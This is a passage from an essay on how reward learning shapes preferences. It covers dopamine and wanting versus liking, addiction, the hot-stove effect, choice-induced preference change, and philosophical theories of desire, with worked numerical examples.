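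The salt experiments don't separate wanting from liking. The rats wanted the lever and also came to like the salt, and over 80% of them made the licking movements of pleasure at the lever itself. Changing dopamine separates the two better. In Wassum's second experiment, a dopamine blocker prevented hunger from making rats go to the food dish more often, but it didn't change how they licked the sugar, a measure of how good it tasted. Amphetamine increases dopamine's effects. In experiments that Zhang and colleagues describe, rats given amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, pressed harder for sugar, but only during the half minute or so that a sugar signal was present.

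Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded from a review and a new study of dopamine depletion that dopamine probably produces wanting, rather than pleasure or learning. (This is Terry Robinson, not Mike Robinson of the salt experiment.) Their claim that dopamine doesn't produce learning is hard to reconcile with the monkey recordings, in which dopamine neurons behaved like a teaching signal. But dopamine could produce both wanting and learning, since the same burst could teach an animal about a cue and draw the animal towards it.

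It is less clear whether dopamine makes salt attractive to a rat that needs it. Robinson and Berridge measured a marker of recent activity in the brains of 21 other rats. When rats short of sodium saw the salt lever, the marker rose most in the nucleus accumbens, but also in the region that contains dopamine neurons. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, found in six rats that dopamine neurons became less active at the taste of salt in normal conditions and more active when the rats were short of sodium. But when they blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, rats short of sodium drank as much salt as before. Wassum's results suggest that rats may need dopamine to approach a signal for salt, even if they don't need it to drink salt. Giving rats the blocker just before they saw the salt lever would test this.

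### Addiction

Incentive sensitization, Terry Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, applies the same idea to drugs. Repeated large doses of a drug such as cocaine or heroin make the brain's dopamine systems lastingly more reactive. In the equation, κ for the drug stays above 1. Signals such as a syringe or a dealer's street then produce increasingly strong wanting, though the drug gives no more pleasure and perhaps less. The theory also explains why people relapse long after withdrawal is over, when they no longer need the drug to stop feeling ill.

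Zhang and colleagues' best evidence comes from rats that had learned that one signal was followed by a second, and the second by sugar. Some of the rats then received repeated large doses of amphetamine, followed by a month without it. Normally, neurons in the ventral pallidum responded most to the first signal. In the treated rats, the response shifted to the second signal, while the response to the sugar stayed the same. The shift was there the first time the rats met the signals again, so they had not learned it by finding that the sugar was now better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result supports the theory only if rats also want the second signal most, and they point out that rats went to the sugar dish far more during the second signal than during the first.

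For people, Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes cocaine users who worked for infusions of cocaine, and chose them over salt water, when the dose was too low for them to report any pleasure or arousal. He also describes an experiment in which thirsty volunteers saw happy faces too briefly to notice them. They then poured and drank more of a fruit drink than volunteers who had seen neutral faces, though they reported no change in mood. Both results suggest that people can be drawn to something without noticing any pleasure. Neither shows wanting growing over years of drug use while pleasure stays the same, which is what the theory claims about addiction. Berridge (2022) returned to the theory in a chapter called *Is addiction a brain disease?*

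A supporter of the learned-value account can explain much of addiction without sensitization. Robinson and Berridge quote Roy Wise, who argued in 2012 that a drug's past effects establish the present craving for it. On this view, an intense first year of use leaves the drug with a high cached value, which later disappointments correct slowly. Cocaine also prolongs the effects of dopamine, so the brain may register a positive prediction error at every dose, whatever the person feels. Craving could then keep growing through ordinary learning.

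That explanation doesn't work for the rats treated with amphetamine, because their signals had come before sugar and never before the drug. But an experiment on rats and sugar is limited evidence about a person's craving for heroin. The salt experiment is also weaker evidence about drug craving than Robinson and Berridge suggest when they ask how much more intense craving could become for drugs that were pleasant to begin with. It shows that a bodily need can transform a signal's appeal, but a drug user's brain has no innate need for cocaine.

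### What the expectation account has to give up

Nothing good had ever followed the salt lever, so the rats can't have learned to like it from reward. They had learned only what came after it. A preference can therefore depend on learning without being learned from reward, so a theory that traces every preference to past rewards claims too much.

The claim that preferences are estimates of reward holds up better if the brain can make the estimate on the spot. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed a form of model-based evaluation that works out what an outcome would be worth now, even if the animal has never tasted it in its present state. Zhang and colleagues agree that such a model might explain the salt results. They object that wanting rises when a signal appears and fades almost as soon as the signal ends, whereas a plan based on looking ahead should last. But a rat may look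 ahead to the salt only when something like the lever reminds it of salt, and then its estimate would also rise and fall as the lever comes and goes.

The lever lost most of its attraction once the rats' sodium was back to normal. The attraction therefore depended on the need for salt throughout, and gnawing the lever had not turned it into an acquired reward.

Cached values still seem to describe well why full rats kept pressing the lever, and most of what people work for is further from any bodily need than that lever was. The accountant's certificate, for example, is several steps away from a meal. If she came into money halfway through the course, she might have to live with it for a while before she wanted a better salary less.

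## How does new experience change what people find rewarding?

Suppose the accountant qualifies and gets two job offers, one from a bank and one from a hospital. She likes them about equally and takes the bank's. A year later, she would much rather work at the bank. She may have found the job better than she expected and corrected her estimate. She may have come to enjoy reconciling accounts, which used to be a chore. Her friends may have had a bad year, so her salary looks good next to theirs. Or she may like the bank more because she chose it.

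A person's preference for her job can grow stronger for different reasons that look the same to an onlooker, but the reason affects what would make the preference disappear. If her friends became rich, a preference based on comparing her salary with theirs would fade, but one based on a new pleasure in the work itself would not.

### Correcting a mistaken expectation

Now suppose she expected the job to be worth 8, but it turns out to be worth 5 every month. With a learning rate of 0.5, her estimate falls to 6.5, then 5.75, then about 5.4, and eventually settles at 5. The job's reward was 5 all along, so only her forecast has changed. (Whether a disappointment like this reveals her values or changes them is a separate question.) If a friend at the bank had told her this beforehand and she had believed it, she would never have wanted the job so much.

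Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, gave 300 people a false expectation and observed how experience affected it. The participants drew balls from two bags with the same proportions of blue and yellow balls. In the first 16 draws, a computer drew 12 times from one bag and 4 times from the other. Three quarters of the balls drawn from each bag were the same colour, say blue. But most of the blue balls came from the bag the computer used more, and participants estimated that the chance of blue was 10 to 13 percentage points higher in that bag.

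They then learned that one colour would earn points, and made 84 draws of their own. At first they favoured the bag they wrongly thought was better. By the end they no longer reliably favoured either, and their estimates for the two bags differed by only 2 to 4 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The points had the same value throughout, so the participants changed their minds about the bags without changing what they found rewarding.

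### Coming to like the thing itself

Around 1980, the psychologists Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller studied chilli eating in a Mexican village. The youngest children disliked the burn, but they ate chilli at family meals in small amounts that grew over the years, and most came to like it while they were still children. Adults who liked chilli still felt the burn and enjoyed it. Someone who hates chilli usually knows exactly what it will feel like, so a mistaken forecast can't explain how people come to love it.

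People may come to like the burn because value spreads back to it from the food and company that go with it, as it spread from the juice to the light in the monkey experiments. But the village's dogs and pigs often ate leftovers seasoned with chilli, and Rozin found none that preferred it. He and his colleagues also tried to give laboratory rats a taste for chilli and mostly failed. Getting calories along with the burn is evidently not enough to create a liking for it. Rozin suggested that people may learn to enjoy the alarm the burn causes because they know it is harmless, as they do on a roller coaster. The children may also have learned from seeing adults enjoy chilli, and the village study couldn't separate these explanations.

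Animals learn to prefer mild flavours that come with nutrients. In experiments by Anthony Sclafani and others, rats drank one flavour while a tube delivered a sugar or starch solution directly into their stomachs, and another while it delivered water. The rats came to strongly prefer the first flavour, and could keep preferring it when neither flavour came with nutrients. Similar experiments on people have given mixed results.

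The rats' choices don't show whether the flavour now tastes better or has only become a signal for calories. The licks and gapes that Berridge uses to measure liking can help distinguish these possibilities. If the flavour does taste better, the experience of drinking it has changed, and correcting the rat's beliefs about calories need not reverse that change.

### When the standard of comparison moves

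A dollar feels much better when the alternative was nothing than when it was ten dollars. Many researchers explain this by range adaptation, in which the brain rescales each outcome according to the best and worst available:

rescaled reward = (r − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, proposed a simpler explanation. People set out to get the best thing available, and succeeding is itself a reward:

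goal-based reward = w·G + (1 − w)·r

- r is the outcome, on a scale where the largest reward in the experiment counts as 1.
- G is 1 if the person got the best outcome available and 0 if not.
- w, between 0 and 1, is the weight the person gives to reaching the goal.

The table sets w at 0.5 and treats ten dollars as the largest reward.

| Outcome | Rescaled reward | Goal-based reward |
|---|---|---|
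| $1 when the alternative was $0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| $1 when the alternative was $10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| $10 when the alternative was $1 | 1 | 1 |

Both formulas make the dollar more rewarding when the alternative was nothing, and both predict a mistake that people make in experiments. In the largest dataset that Molinaro and Collins reanalysed, 800 people learned to choose between symbols in fixed pairs. A win was worth 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others. The better symbol in each pair won 75% of the time and the worse one 25%.

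The experimenters then mixed up the pairs. One new choice was between a symbol that won 10 points a quarter of the time, worth 2.5 on average, and one that won 1 point three quarters of the time, worth 0.75. People chose the more valuable symbol, which had been the worse option in its original pair, only 42% of the time. The less valuable symbol had been the better option in its pair. Similarly, someone might be fonder of the best café in a small town than of the fifth-best café in a city, even if the city café is better.

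More information during learning didn't prevent this. Participants who also saw how many points the symbol they hadn't chosen would have earned gave more weight to the goal than those who saw only their own result (average w of 0.60 against 0.53). Molinaro and Collins suggest that this information helped participants tell whether they had picked the better symbol, so they relied less on the number of points.

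Molinaro and Collins compared the models by estimating how likely each was to have produced each person's choices. In the data from the 800 people, the goal model had the highest average probability, at 0.34, compared with 0.19 for range adaptation. The goal model also did slightly better in a set of 75 people, most of whom had schizophrenia or a related disorder. Range adaptation did slightly better in a third set of 60 people, with 0.52 compared with 0.45 for the goal model.

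They also tested a model that partly relied on an actor instead of stored values. Its shares were 0.20, 0 and 0.03. Hayden and Niv had cited a similar mistake as evidence that people may not store values, but these results suggest that people often do, in a form that depends on the alternatives.

None of these experiments had been designed to separate the goal model from range adaptation, so Molinaro and Collins designed one to do so. Fifty people learned about two sets of three symbols. In each set, the symbols were worth about 14, 50 and 86 points. People often saw all three symbols of a set together. When they saw only two, the middle symbol appeared only with the low one in the first set and only with the high one in the second.

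Both middle symbols were worth 50 in a set that ran from 14 to 86, so range adaptation gives each a value of (50 − 14) / (86 − 14) = 0.5. The first was the best available in half its appearances, and the second never was. If w is 0.5 and the largest reward is 100 points, the goal model gives them average values of 0.5 and 0.25. When people later chose between the two, they picked the first 76% of the time. They also rated the first at about 56 out of 100 and the second at about 39.

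Range adaptation would predict the same result if people treated each pair as a separate context, with its own best and worst outcomes. In a further experiment, Molinaro and Collins encouraged people to think of all three symbols as one set by leaving the third symbol and its outcome on the screen even when nobody could choose it, and the preference remained.

This makes the goal model the better explanation of that experiment, though people may also rescale rewards to some extent. Molinaro and Collins didn't test a rival idea, that people value an outcome by its rank among the others. They also assumed that everyone's goal was to pick the best symbol, but some participants may just have wanted to finish quickly.

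If reaching a goal is a reward, changing the goal can change how rewarding the same outcome is. An exam mark of 70 is a success for an accountant who wanted to pass and a failure for one who wanted to come top.

### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate a set of household products, such as a toaster and a radio. He let each woman choose one of two products as a present and then asked her to rate all the products again. The women tended to rate the product they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. Psychologists call this spreading, and most took it as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more. According to the most influential explanation, people feel uncomfortable about giving up something good, and reduce the discomfort by thinking less of what they gave up.

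Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the ratings could move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman's real liking is 6 for the toaster and 4 for the radio, but on the first day she carelessly rates both at 5. She chooses the toaster because she likes it more. If she rates them accurately the second time, the toaster's rating rises by 1 and the radio's falls by 1. Her choice revealed a preference that the first ratings missed, but didn't change it.

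The size of this false effect depends on how well choices reflect preferences. If women like her always chose the product they liked more, the average spread would be 2. If they did so three quarters of the time, it would be (0.75 × 2) − (0.25 × 2) = 1. If they chose at random, it would be 0. Chen and Risen's objection therefore matters less when choices are more random. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a study of preferences for smells, describes how Sagarin and Skowronski made this point in reply.

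In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi argued that the mathematical proof behind the objection is incorrect as stated. But the toaster example doesn't depend on that proof, and is enough to show that Brehm's design can produce spreading without any change in preference.

One solution is to have a second group rate the products twice before choosing. Their choice can't affect ratings they have already given, so any spread in their ratings must have another cause. A greater spread in the group that chose after the first rating but before the second would be evidence that choosing changed their preferences.

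Another solution is to make the choice independent of what people like. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment in which Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan did this with a "blind choice". People believed they were choosing between options that flashed up too briefly to see. The options were dummies, so the choice could not reveal a preference. People still gave higher ratings afterwards to what they thought they had chosen, but not when they believed a computer had made the choice.

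Other experimenters ask people which of two faces they prefer, then use sleight of hand to give them the photograph they rejected as if it were the one they chose. Many people don't notice, and later tend to like that face more.

Studies of young children and monkeys are less convincing. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a review of these methods, describes experiments in which four-year-olds chose objects without knowing what they were, and capuchin monkeys seemed to choose an object that the experimenter had actually assigned. The review calls these designs elegant but says other shortcomings make the findings hard to interpret.

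Ordinary reward learning does not easily explain the blind-choice result, because people had received nothing new that could produce a prediction error. They may have reasoned that if they chose something, they must like it, an inference much like the one Lepper suggested for the children who drew for a certificate. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from earlier research that choosing changes preferences mostly when they are already weak or uncertain. Choosing the bank could therefore lead the accountant to prefer it if she was indifferent, but is unlikely to make her love a job she hates. Even a small change can have lasting consequences, though, if it affects what she tries next.

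### Why early experience can have lasting effects

Someone who tries an activity and has a bad time may never try it again, and so never find out that the first time was unlucky. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot-stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain, who remarked that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on any stove again, even a cold one (mentioned in Fujikawa, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*).

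Suppose sixteen people try an activity that gives +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so it is worth 0 on average. They start with an estimate of 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, and stop as soon as their estimate falls below 0. With average luck, this happens:

| Attempt | People trying | People who then stop | Their final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | −0.125 |
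| 4 | 2 | 1 | −0.06 |

The eight people who start badly leave with an estimate of −0.5 and never correct it, because they don't come back. The eight who start well have an estimate of +0.5, which is just as wrong, but they return and learn more about the activity. After four attempts, fifteen of the sixteen think the activity is worse than it is.

People who stop lose nothing, because the activity was worth 0 on average. But suppose it gives +1 in 60% of attempts and −1 in the rest, which makes it worth 0.2 on average. With this learning rate, one bad experience is still enough to make anyone stop, so 40% of the people who are left give up at each attempt. After five attempts, only about 8% remain, and the others have given up an activity that was worth continuing.

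People can come to undervalue a thing without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who tries something twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. If the true average is 0 and the first two tries average +1, the ten new results usually pull the overall average down to about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single new result usually leaves the overall average at about −0.67. When results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of the learners' final averages is −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up below 0.

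Careful reasoning removes only part of the bias toward low estimates. Denrell shows that learners who allow correctly for how little they have seen are right on average. But in the standard case he analyses, most of them still end up with an estimate that is slightly too low, and a few high estimates balance these out. The bias disappears in the long run for any learner who keeps gathering results.

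The second experiment by Vanlooy and colleagues suggests that false beliefs can last longer when people are trying to avoid losses. It used the same two identical bags, but people started with £5 and lost points whenever they drew one of the colours. They corrected their mistaken belief that the bags differed when losses were common, but when losses were rare, their estimates for the two bags still differed by 7 percentage points after 84 draws, compared with about 9 at the start. Someone who avoids a loss three times out of four has little reason to try the other bag.

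This is weaker evidence for a difference between gains and losses than it may seem. In the first experiment, the group for whom gains were common ended with a difference of 4 points. Each group had about 150 people and the estimates varied a lot, so chance could easily explain the gap between 4 and 7.

Evidence from outside the laboratory also has more than one explanation. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, cites a study of senior managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks. In their later jobs they held less debt and invested less. They may have been avoiding risks that would usually have paid off, or they may have learned something true about debt. Mistrust is a clearer case of avoidance preventing learning, because people who think strangers will cheat them avoid dealing with strangers and so rarely find out that many are honest.

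### What breaks the loop

People often try something they dislike again because of someone else. According to the same summary, friends and bosses expose people to things they would otherwise avoid. Family meals in the village Rozin studied probably exposed children to chilli in this way. A child who could have avoided it after the first mouthful would have had little chance to come to like it.

Watching what other people choose can also help, even when most of them have made the same mistake. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, simulated learners who chose between a safe option that always paid 1 and a risky one that paid 1.5 on average. Learners on their own came to prefer the safe option if

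a(β + 1) > 2

where a is the learning rate and β is how strictly they stick to whatever has seemed best so far. (A β of 0 means choosing at random.) With a learning rate of 0.5, this happens once β is above 3.

Simulated learners in groups of ten chose the risky option more often over a wide range of learning rates when they sometimes copied one another. Copying occasionally led them back to an option they had given up, and they could then discover that it was better than they had thought. But copying the majority too closely made things worse in some cases. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier also ran online experiments with 585 people, whose choices followed the pattern the model predicted.

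People are slow to switch to an option that has improved, partly because they don't see what they are missing. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* tested this with options that got better or worse over time. When people saw only the results of their own choices, they picked the best option 67% of the time after a decline but 44% of the time after an improvement. When they also saw what the other option would have given them, the figures were 64% and 52%. The extra information roughly halved the gap, from 23 percentage points to 12, so people were slow to change for some other reason as well.

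People can also learn more slowly, so that one bad day counts for less. Denrell and March found that people are more willing to take risks and try new things when their learning is slower, less precise or less reliably remembered. But they also persist longer with things that really are bad, as when someone tries a hobby twenty times after rightly disliking it the first time.

Returning to an abandoned activity may not be enough to make it rewarding if the person has missed years of practice. Safron (2019), in *Multilevel Evolutionary Developmental Optimization (MEDO)*, imagines someone who has a few bad apples early on and always picks oranges afterwards. If picking fruit takes skill, she gets better at finding good oranges, and oranges become more rewarding for her than apples. Similarly, two children may enjoy the piano equally until one has a bad first lesson and gives up. At forty, she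 may be right that she wouldn't enjoy an evening at the piano, although she could have if that lesson had gone better.

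## Is a preference the same thing as an expectation of reward?

The woman who gave up the piano doesn't want to play it and probably wouldn't enjoy it if she did. Heroin is a harder case for the view that preferences are expectations of reward, because it would strongly affect almost anyone's reward system, yet most people don't want it. A reader of *Human preferences as RL critic values* raised this objection in the comments, writing that his critic would get excited if he took heroin, but that it would be wrong to say he prefers it.

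### Heroin

Herd answered that someone deciding about heroin also imagines what comes after the high, such as stealing to pay for the next dose, and the critic assigns those consequences a very low value. The decision then depends on the rough total of the high and what follows. Suppose the high has a value of 50 and the life that follows has a value of −10 a month for five years, starting next month. With a discount factor of 0.9 a month, the losses come to about −90 and the total is −40. With a discount factor of 0.5, the losses come to only −10 and the total is +40. So Herd's answer works for people who give enough weight to the future. Herd accepts that someone who never thought of the consequences would decide based on the high alone.

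If Herd is right, people should want heroin when they can have it safely, and some would. British hospitals give patients heroin for severe pain, under the name diamorphine, and people who would never buy it from a dealer accept it there, though they also want pain relief. But others would probably turn down even one safe dose offered for pleasure, and Herd's sum doesn't explain why.

The objector thought his refusal to take heroin was in his actor. His critic had trained the actor over a lifetime, and the resulting habits happened to steer him away from the drug, so someone who studied only his reward circuitry would wrongly conclude that he valued it. Herd partly agreed, but thought the information behind the refusal would be in both the actor and the critic, and that the critic controlled the actor except where the actor had generalised badly from its training.

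The two explanations predict different behaviour. If the critic is rating imagined consequences, the refusal should weaken once a person believes the dose is safe. If the refusal is a learned policy, it should persist despite that belief, but it might fail when the offer looks unfamiliar, as with an unnamed pill at a party. Neither Herd nor the objector had such evidence.

A simpler answer is that the objection rests on confusing the reward heroin would bring with the reward a person has learned to expect from it. Steven Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him more or less unmoved. He suggests that first-hand experience changes learned values a great deal and hearsay changes them very little, which is why people get addicted to cocaine by taking it and not by reading about it. If so, the critic in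 someone who has never tried heroin predicts little reward from it, and there is no conflict to explain.

This answer narrows the claim. Byrnes does *expect* cocaine to be rewarding, in the ordinary sense of the word, and he still doesn't want it. So if a preference is an expectation of reward, that expectation has to be the critic's learned estimate, not just a belief about what would feel good.

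### The experience machine

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick described a more extreme case, a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. They would believe they were making friends or writing a great novel. Nozick thought people had good reason not to plug in for life, because they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

Suppose a mother turns the machine down even though she accepts that it would bring her more reward than her real life. If reward were what she wanted, she would plug in. But reward can produce a want without being the thing wanted. Through years of her daughter's company, she may have learned to attach a high value to the thought of her daughter being safe and happy. Inside the machine she would believe they were together, but she decides beforehand, when she imagines her daughter growing up without her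 and judges that future by the values she has now.

Byrnes makes the same point about brains in general. In his account, a brain judges a plan by its current learned values, even if the person knows that the plan would bring a different amount of reward. Knowing this doesn't change the learned values. To want reward itself, a person needs a concept of feeling good, and that concept has to acquire value in the same way other concepts do. Most people want to feel good to some extent, but almost all of them want other things too.

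Some people say they would plug in, as long as they could forget having done so. Others may refuse only because they distrust the machine or dislike drastic changes. The thought experiment therefore doesn't measure how much people care about reality. But if one person believes that the machine works and refuses it for her daughter's sake, then at least one preference is for something other than reward.

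### The reward theory of desire

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), most philosophers with a theory of desire connect it with action. On their view, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The philosopher Warren Quinn challenged such theories with an imaginary man who turns on every radio he comes across, but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition, but it seems odd to say that he wants the radios on.

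Timothy Schroeder proposed that to desire something is for the brain to treat it as a reward, meaning that the brain uses its representation of that thing to drive reward-based learning. In one example, Juan is learning to dance. When he steps back at the right moment, his partner smiles, and his brain releases a positive learning signal. On Schroeder's theory, Juan therefore desires the smile, or more likely the approval it shows. Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* describes desiring something for its own sake as a brain state that commonly causes impulses to act but could exist without causing any.

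The theory explains changes in motivation well. A tired father may do less for his child than usual without caring any less, because his desire can stay just as strong while having less effect on what he does. But the theory also implies that a creature unable to move or feel could desire sunny days, as long as it could represent them and learn from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that this can be hard to accept.

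Schroeder's argument also depends on treating two meanings of "reward" as one, as a review of his earlier book, *Three Faces of Desire*, points out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In ordinary speech, to reward people is to give them something they desire. In learning theory, a reward is whatever drives a certain kind of learning. If the two are the same, a theory of that learning will also explain desire. But a man injected with heroin against his will gets the learning signal without getting anything he desired. Schroeder could reply that the drug produces the signal chemically, whereas his theory is about signals that come from the brain's representation of having got something.

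### Received or expected?

Schroeder's theory connects desire with the reward a person receives, so it competes with the claim that preferences are *expectations* of reward. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, bases desire on the same brain system but argues that it is connected with the system's predictions.

Pober gives two examples. Marge is sure that she will hate frog legs, tries them to please her host, and loves them. Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child, buys one as an adult. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. If desire depends on the reward received, Marge had desired frog legs all along, and Homer did not desire the Milky Way even as his mouth watered. A defender of the original theory can say that Marge had always desired things that taste like chicken, and didn't know that frog legs do. Pober thinks it more natural to say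 that Homer wanted the chocolate bar and that Marge came to want frog legs only after tasting them.

His main argument is that desires make people try to get things, so a desire has to be active before the person has the thing. The brain registers the reward from the chocolate only once it is in Homer's mouth, which is too late to explain why he bought it. A forecast of reward can be active early enough, as when the monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to the light before the juice came.

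Arpaly and Schroeder had considered and rejected this view because a desire, unlike a prediction, is neither true nor false. If someone wants it to be sunny in Boston tomorrow and it rains, the desire was not false. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have exactly the same content, that it will be sunny in Boston, but differ in what a person should do with them. If it rains, the person should give up the belief, but if she had a machine that controlled the weather, she should use it to satisfy the desire.

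This reply seems right, but it means that an estimate of reward is a preference only because of how the brain uses it. A pharmacologist might predict very accurately how rewarding heroin would be for her, yet have no wish to take it. Her prediction is also an estimate of reward, but it doesn't guide her choices the way the critic's estimate does.

The choice between received and expected reward also affects how much we should blame addicts. Pober and his opponents agree that an addict's brain consistently predicts more reward from the drug than the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that part of the addict's motivation comes from this false forecast rather than from desire. Since people are responsible for what they do out of their desires, they argue, we should blame the addict less. If desires are forecasts, as Pober thinks, the excess is part of the desire and this excuse fails,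 though there may be others.

A reviewer of Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts the excuse for a different reason. Most people would think a little less badly of a parent who left small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine than of one who did it to watch football. Arpaly and Schroeder explain this partly by saying that the addict's cravings are out of proportion to the desire. The reviewer answers that a craving is just what a strong, unsatisfied desire feels like.

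The reviewer also questions whether all desires belong to the reward system. Rats genetically engineered to lack dopamine starve unless someone feeds or stimulates them, but this may show only that desires need dopamine to lead to action. Some desires might come from judging what would be best, regardless of how rewarding it is. That could explain how people resist a temptation that is stronger than any reward they expect from resisting it. If such desires exist, some preferences are not expectations of reward. A supporter of the reward theory would say that acting well has itself gained value through learning. Both explanations fit a person who resists a drink, so self-control alone doesn't show which is right.

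The reviewer also objects that the theory implies everyone is an egoist, but a reward theorist can point to the mother who refuses the experience machine.

### How people divide up their options

Sara Aronowitz thinks that reward leaves out part of what people value, even if their brains are excellent reinforcement learners. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer believes that eating meat and dairy together matters. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or mild?", and the question she asks affects what she eats. Aronowitz argues that Masha still partly values her old way of life, because it continues to shape how she divides up her options.

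In some machines, though perhaps not in people, such divisions only reflect what is rewarded. An engineer who builds a robot to trim the hedges of a maze will make it register their height, but a robot that only has to find its way out doesn't need to. The engineer first decides what to reward, and the best way to divide up the maze follows from that.

People's divisions also have other sources. In one experiment Aronowitz cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, where French tends to use a new verb and German doesn't. This difference probably comes from language, not from how rewarding the speakers find changes of direction. Aronowitz adds that a brain would have to do a lot of work to redraw all its divisions whenever its values changed,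 so old divisions can easily outlast the values that produced them.

But the experiment shows only that some divisions don't come from reward, not that they are values. Marking a change of direction hardly seems to be a value. Aronowitz says she couldn't find any research on whether people's past values still affect how they divide up their options.

In another of Aronowitz's examples, Hamza cares about birds and is buying windows. He compares single with double glazing and chooses double, which is slightly safer for birds. He knows that windows with a visible coating are much safer, but he doesn't think about coatings when he chooses. If values come only from reward, Hamza values birds and has planned badly. She calls him ambivalent if he keeps doing this, and thinks he could reasonably resolve the conflict either by changing how he plans or by caring less about birds.

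One way to find out would be for the shop assistant to mention coatings. If Hamza changed his order at once and was annoyed with himself, he had probably just overlooked them. If he kept finding reasons not to bother, "ambivalent" would describe him better. Either way, to predict his purchase we would have needed to know which options he was comparing as well as his learned values.

Byrnes argues that people value their thoughts about outcomes, not outcomes directly. A thought includes some features of an outcome and ignores others. Suppose someone can choose as a prize either five lovely plates or a set of fifteen that contains the same five and ten ugly ones. She may take the fifteen because she gets more plates. If the choice is between the fifteen and five ordinary plates, she may take the ordinary ones because they look better as a set. But she prefers the five lovely plates to the ordinary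 ones, so her preferences are circular.

Byrnes says nobody has done exactly this experiment. A reader objected that nobody would turn down the fifteen plates for the ordinary ones, since five of the fifteen are better. Byrnes answered that people might not think of splitting the set, especially if the good plates were mixed with chipped ones.

If a preference were an estimate of the reward an outcome would actually bring, thinking about the outcome differently should change the preference only if the person learned something new. Her circular choices make sense if a preference is instead an estimate of the reward from the outcome *as she is thinking of it*. Someone who holds that preferences are expectations of reward can accept this, but then there may be no single answer to how much she wants the fifteen plates.

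### Reward as evidence

John Wentworth and David Lorell think instead that people use reward as *evidence* of what their values are. In their example, someone tries escamoles for the first time and enjoys them, so he concludes that he values them. When he learns that they are ant larvae, he feels disgusted. He then realises that the thought of insects in his mouth would disgust him automatically, whatever his values, so the disgust isn't good evidence that he doesn't value escamoles.

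Suppose he first thinks there is a 30% chance that he doesn't value them. If disgust were 90% likely in that case and 10% likely otherwise, feeling it should raise the 30% to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. But if he would feel disgusted either way, the figure should stay at 30%. By contrast, a bad experience lowers a cached value whatever caused the experience.

Wentworth and Lorell's view therefore predicts that when a person finds out why an experience was bad, this can undo the experience's effect on what they want. Dickinson's holiday in Sicily suggests a limit to this prediction. He could presumably have blamed the wine for his sickness, but he still gagged on the watermelon the next morning. Wentworth and Lorell allow that some disgust may remain and that people can override it. Their account seems to describe people's considered judgements better than their appetites.

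They claim only that people reason as if the brain contained a set of true values to be discovered, not that it does. Wentworth compares values to a computer-generated apple on a television screen. The apple isn't real, but viewers can still learn things about it, and if half the screen goes blue, they will blame the television rather than the apple.

Critics replied that if there is no real apple, nothing determines what counts as a fault. Suppose a man who loves singing finds it meaningless while he is ill. The illness may be hiding his love of singing, or he may love singing only when he is well. Wentworth accepts that the evidence can leave such questions open. He compares this to estimating a gas's temperature from the speeds of its particles, which leaves a little uncertainty even if we know every speed. But that uncertainty is tiny when there are enough particles, while both descriptions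 of the singer could fit everything he ever feels.

### Did he discover a value or change one?

Suppose a teacher has wanted for fifteen years to keep sheep on a remote island. At fifty he sells his flat and goes, and within a year he dislikes the life and wants to leave. He may have discovered that it never suited him, or he may have changed.

On Schroeder's theory, if life on the island never brought the teacher any reward, he never desired it. He may have desired something else, such as quiet, and wrongly believed that the island would provide it. On Pober's theory, he desired that life for fifteen years and then stopped. Schroeder and Pober could agree about everything the teacher did and felt, so watching him won't show which of them is right. But Pober's theory explains more directly why he sold his flat.

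Byrnes would add that nobody can like or dislike something they have never thought of. If we ask a woman whether she already liked her boyfriend a year before she first heard of him, she will probably say no, even if she would have liked him immediately. Likewise, the teacher can't have disliked the smell of wet sheep at thirty-five if it had never crossed his mind. It can still be true that he *would* have disliked it, and we could in principle find that out.

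How his disappointment changes over time offers some evidence. Suppose he expects the life to be worth 8 a month and has a learning rate of 0.5. The table compares a life that is worth 2 to him from the start with one that starts at 8 and falls by 1 each month until it reaches 2.

| Month | Prediction error if the life is worth 2 from the start | Prediction error if it falls from 8 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
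| 1 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
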